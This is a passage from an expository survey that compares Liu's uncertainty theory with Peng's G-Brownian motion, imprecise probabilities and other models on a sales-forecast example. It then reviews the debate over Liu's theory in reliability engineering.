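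Song also gives a parallel to the Liu process. In probability theory, a continuous process with finite total variation and stationary independent increments must be a fixed straight line. In Peng's theory, the accumulated squared variation of G-Brownian motion has all these properties but remains uncertain, since it can grow at any rate between σ₁² and σ₂². A calculus built entirely from ordinary probabilities can therefore combine smooth paths and independent increments with uncertainty.

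However, Peng defines independence differently from Liu. In Peng's theory, Y is independent of X if the range of possible distributions for Y stays the same whatever value X takes. Y can be independent of X without X being independent of Y. Unlike Liu's theory, Peng's has a central limit theorem, which leads to the distribution of the increments.

### The same questions under each method

The table collects the answers. The inputs differ, so a narrower range does not by itself mean a better method.

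| Method | X(5) exceeds 10,000 | First year above forecast, second below |
|---|---|---|
| Liu process | 0.14 | 0.5 |
| Straight line with unknown slope | 0.14 | 0 |
| Unknown trend with fluctuations | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Set of best guesses for that trend | 0.07–0.31 | 0.09–0.10 |
| Belief function, steady trend | 0.2–0.5 | 0 |
| Possibility measure on Lipschitz paths | 0–0.28 | 0–1 |
| Uncertain volatility, no trend | 0–0.017 | 0.11–0.44 |
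| Changing trend within bounds | 0–0.5 | 0–0.96 |

All of these avoid a sure loss except the Liu process, whose belief degrees are not additive.

The methods differ most in how they respond to new data. Suppose first-year sales are 2,000 units above the forecast. In the model with an unknown trend, the estimate of the trend moves to 1,600. In the model with a set of best guesses, the range that represents the expert's hesitation moves to 1,400 to 1,800, a fifth of its former width. After five years of sales, the standard deviation of the trend in both models falls from 2,000 to about 440, and a forecast for the following five years has a standard deviation of about 3,100 instead of 10,247.

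An expert who uses a set of probabilities may still learn nothing from the data. If the expert sets no limits on the best guess, the updated range has no limits either, however many years of sales come in. If the trend can change within fixed bounds, the expert also learns nothing, because independence in Peng's sense leaves the range for the second year unchanged. A Liu forecast even becomes less informative after a surprising first year, as the earlier example of two yearly changes showed. The possibility measure becomes similarly vague, since under the simplest rule for conditional possibility, every second-year excess up to 2,000 in either direction is fully possible.

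The Liu process requires the least input from the expert, because one error and one standard curve are enough, and the straight line requires no more. Belief functions suit an expert who thinks in scenarios, while a credal set suits one who can give limits but not exact figures. Bounds on the trend are easy to state but hard to justify, since the worst case always occurs at the bound.

A Liu process is no easier to compute with than the straight line or the possibility measure, since all three use the same quantile curves. The unknown-trend model has an explicit formula here but usually requires simulation for more complicated equations. Sets of probabilities require a search over their members, and G-Brownian motion requires solving a nonlinear equation that rarely has an explicit solution.

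### Liu's theory in surveys of uncertainty

Specialists usually treat the alternatives to probability as one family. *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories* describes the new models as "not built against probability theory, but in the same spirit", because most of them amount to upper and lower probabilities. *Upper Entropy for 2-Monotone Lower Probabilities* (2026) treats belief functions and necessity measures as special lower probabilities, so one method can be used for all of them. An uncertain measure belongs to this family only when it is additive.

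Cuzzolin therefore groups Liu's theory with general capacities, as an attempt to generalise measure theory, rather than with the theories that make probability more robust. He acknowledges that Liu's school has built an entropy and a calculus but is "quite unimpressed" by its rigour and justification. His assessment is brief, and he is not neutral, since much of his research is on belief functions and he recommends their continuous version, random sets. He also criticises imprecise probability, which he thinks has influenced statistics and applications less than its supporters expected. No alternative is clearly best, which is a reason to prefer the model with an unknown trend when the expert can supply its numbers.

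### The debate in reliability engineering

Reliability engineers have argued about these choices in more detail than anyone else, because they often certify systems that have hardly ever failed. The case for Liu's theory comes mainly from Beihang University in Beijing. In *Measuring reliability under epistemic uncertainty*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2016) require a measure of reliability to compensate for cautious estimates of components and to obey duality. They reject belief functions and p-boxes for failing the first requirement and possibility measures for failing the second, which leaves uncertain measure.

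Kang and colleagues argue against ranges using the example of a system of 30 components that works only if all of them work. Each component has a real reliability of 0.95, but engineers know only that it is between 0.9 and 1. Multiplying the component ranges gives a range of 0.04 to 1 for the system, which Kang and colleagues consider too wide to be useful. If failures are independent, the system's real reliability is 0.95³⁰, or 0.21. The range contains this value, whereas the minimum rule gives a reliability of at least 0.9.

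More knowledge would also narrow the range. If the engineers knew that the components' average reliability was between 0.93 and 0.97, the system's range would be 0.11 to 0.40. Zhang and colleagues repeat the complaint about widening ranges and add that Bayesian results depend heavily on prior knowledge when data are scarce. That is true, but Liu's results depend just as heavily on what the expert says.

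The Beihang measure is less of a departure from probability than this debate suggests. Zeng and colleagues define the "belief reliability" of a component as

N(m / √(Fₐ² + Fₑ²))

where N is the Gaussian distribution function, m is the safety margin, Fₐ measures random variation and Fₑ measures lack of knowledge. With m = 9 and Fₐ = 4, adding Fₑ = 3 lowers the reliability from 0.988 to 0.964. A subjectivist who added an independent Gaussian error for ignorance would get exactly the same number. The disagreement begins only when engineers combine components.

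There, probability can meet the first requirement by separating shared errors from individual ones, as the unknown-trend model does. Take 100 components with m = 9, Fₐ = 2 and Fₑ = 3, so that each has a reliability of 0.994. Multiplying these reliabilities gives 0.53 for the system, while the minimum rule gives 0.994. If each component has its own random variation but all share the same knowledge error, the system has about a 0.90 probability of working. This calculation counts the engineers' caution once instead of a hundred times, but keeps the risk from a hundred separate variations. Kang and colleagues themselves cite work by Troffaes, Walter and Kelly that models common causes of failure with robust Bayesian methods, which use sets of probabilities.

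Other arguments for Liu's theory in this field are weaker. *A numerical approach for hybrid reliability analysis of structures under mixed uncertainties* (2020) rejects subjective probability on the grounds that randomness does not perfectly describe epistemic uncertainty. That objection does not apply to subjective probability, because it measures belief.

Beihang researchers have applied the theory to problems similar to the manufacturer's. In *Belief Reliability Theory and Its Application in a Demand-Driven Uncertain Production System*, Lio and Zu (2024) treat demand exceeding supply as a failure and derive when it first happens. They use an uncertain renewal process, in which events arrive after independent waiting times. Under Liu's rule, if the waiting times have the same distribution, the wait for n events has the distribution of n times a single wait. A probabilist would get this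 distribution by assuming that events arrive at a steady but unknown pace, as in the straight-line model.

Liu, Zou and Xin (2024) compare the two processes more directly in *Comparative Analysis of Stochastic and Uncertain Process Degradation Modeling Based on RQRL*. They model wear first with Brownian motion and then with a Liu process, and analyse how sensitive each model is to sample size and measurement times. Low sensitivity would be an advantage when there are few samples, but the model's forecasts could still be inaccurate.

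The school has also become more ambitious. In *Reliability is a new science*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose axioms for reliability as a science and a new time-dependent measure of uncertainty called Biandong Statistics. They also describe a 2017 conference panel on whether reliability is a science. Its chair, Nozer Singpurwalla, drew on Bayesian inference as the unifying principle for decisions under uncertainty.
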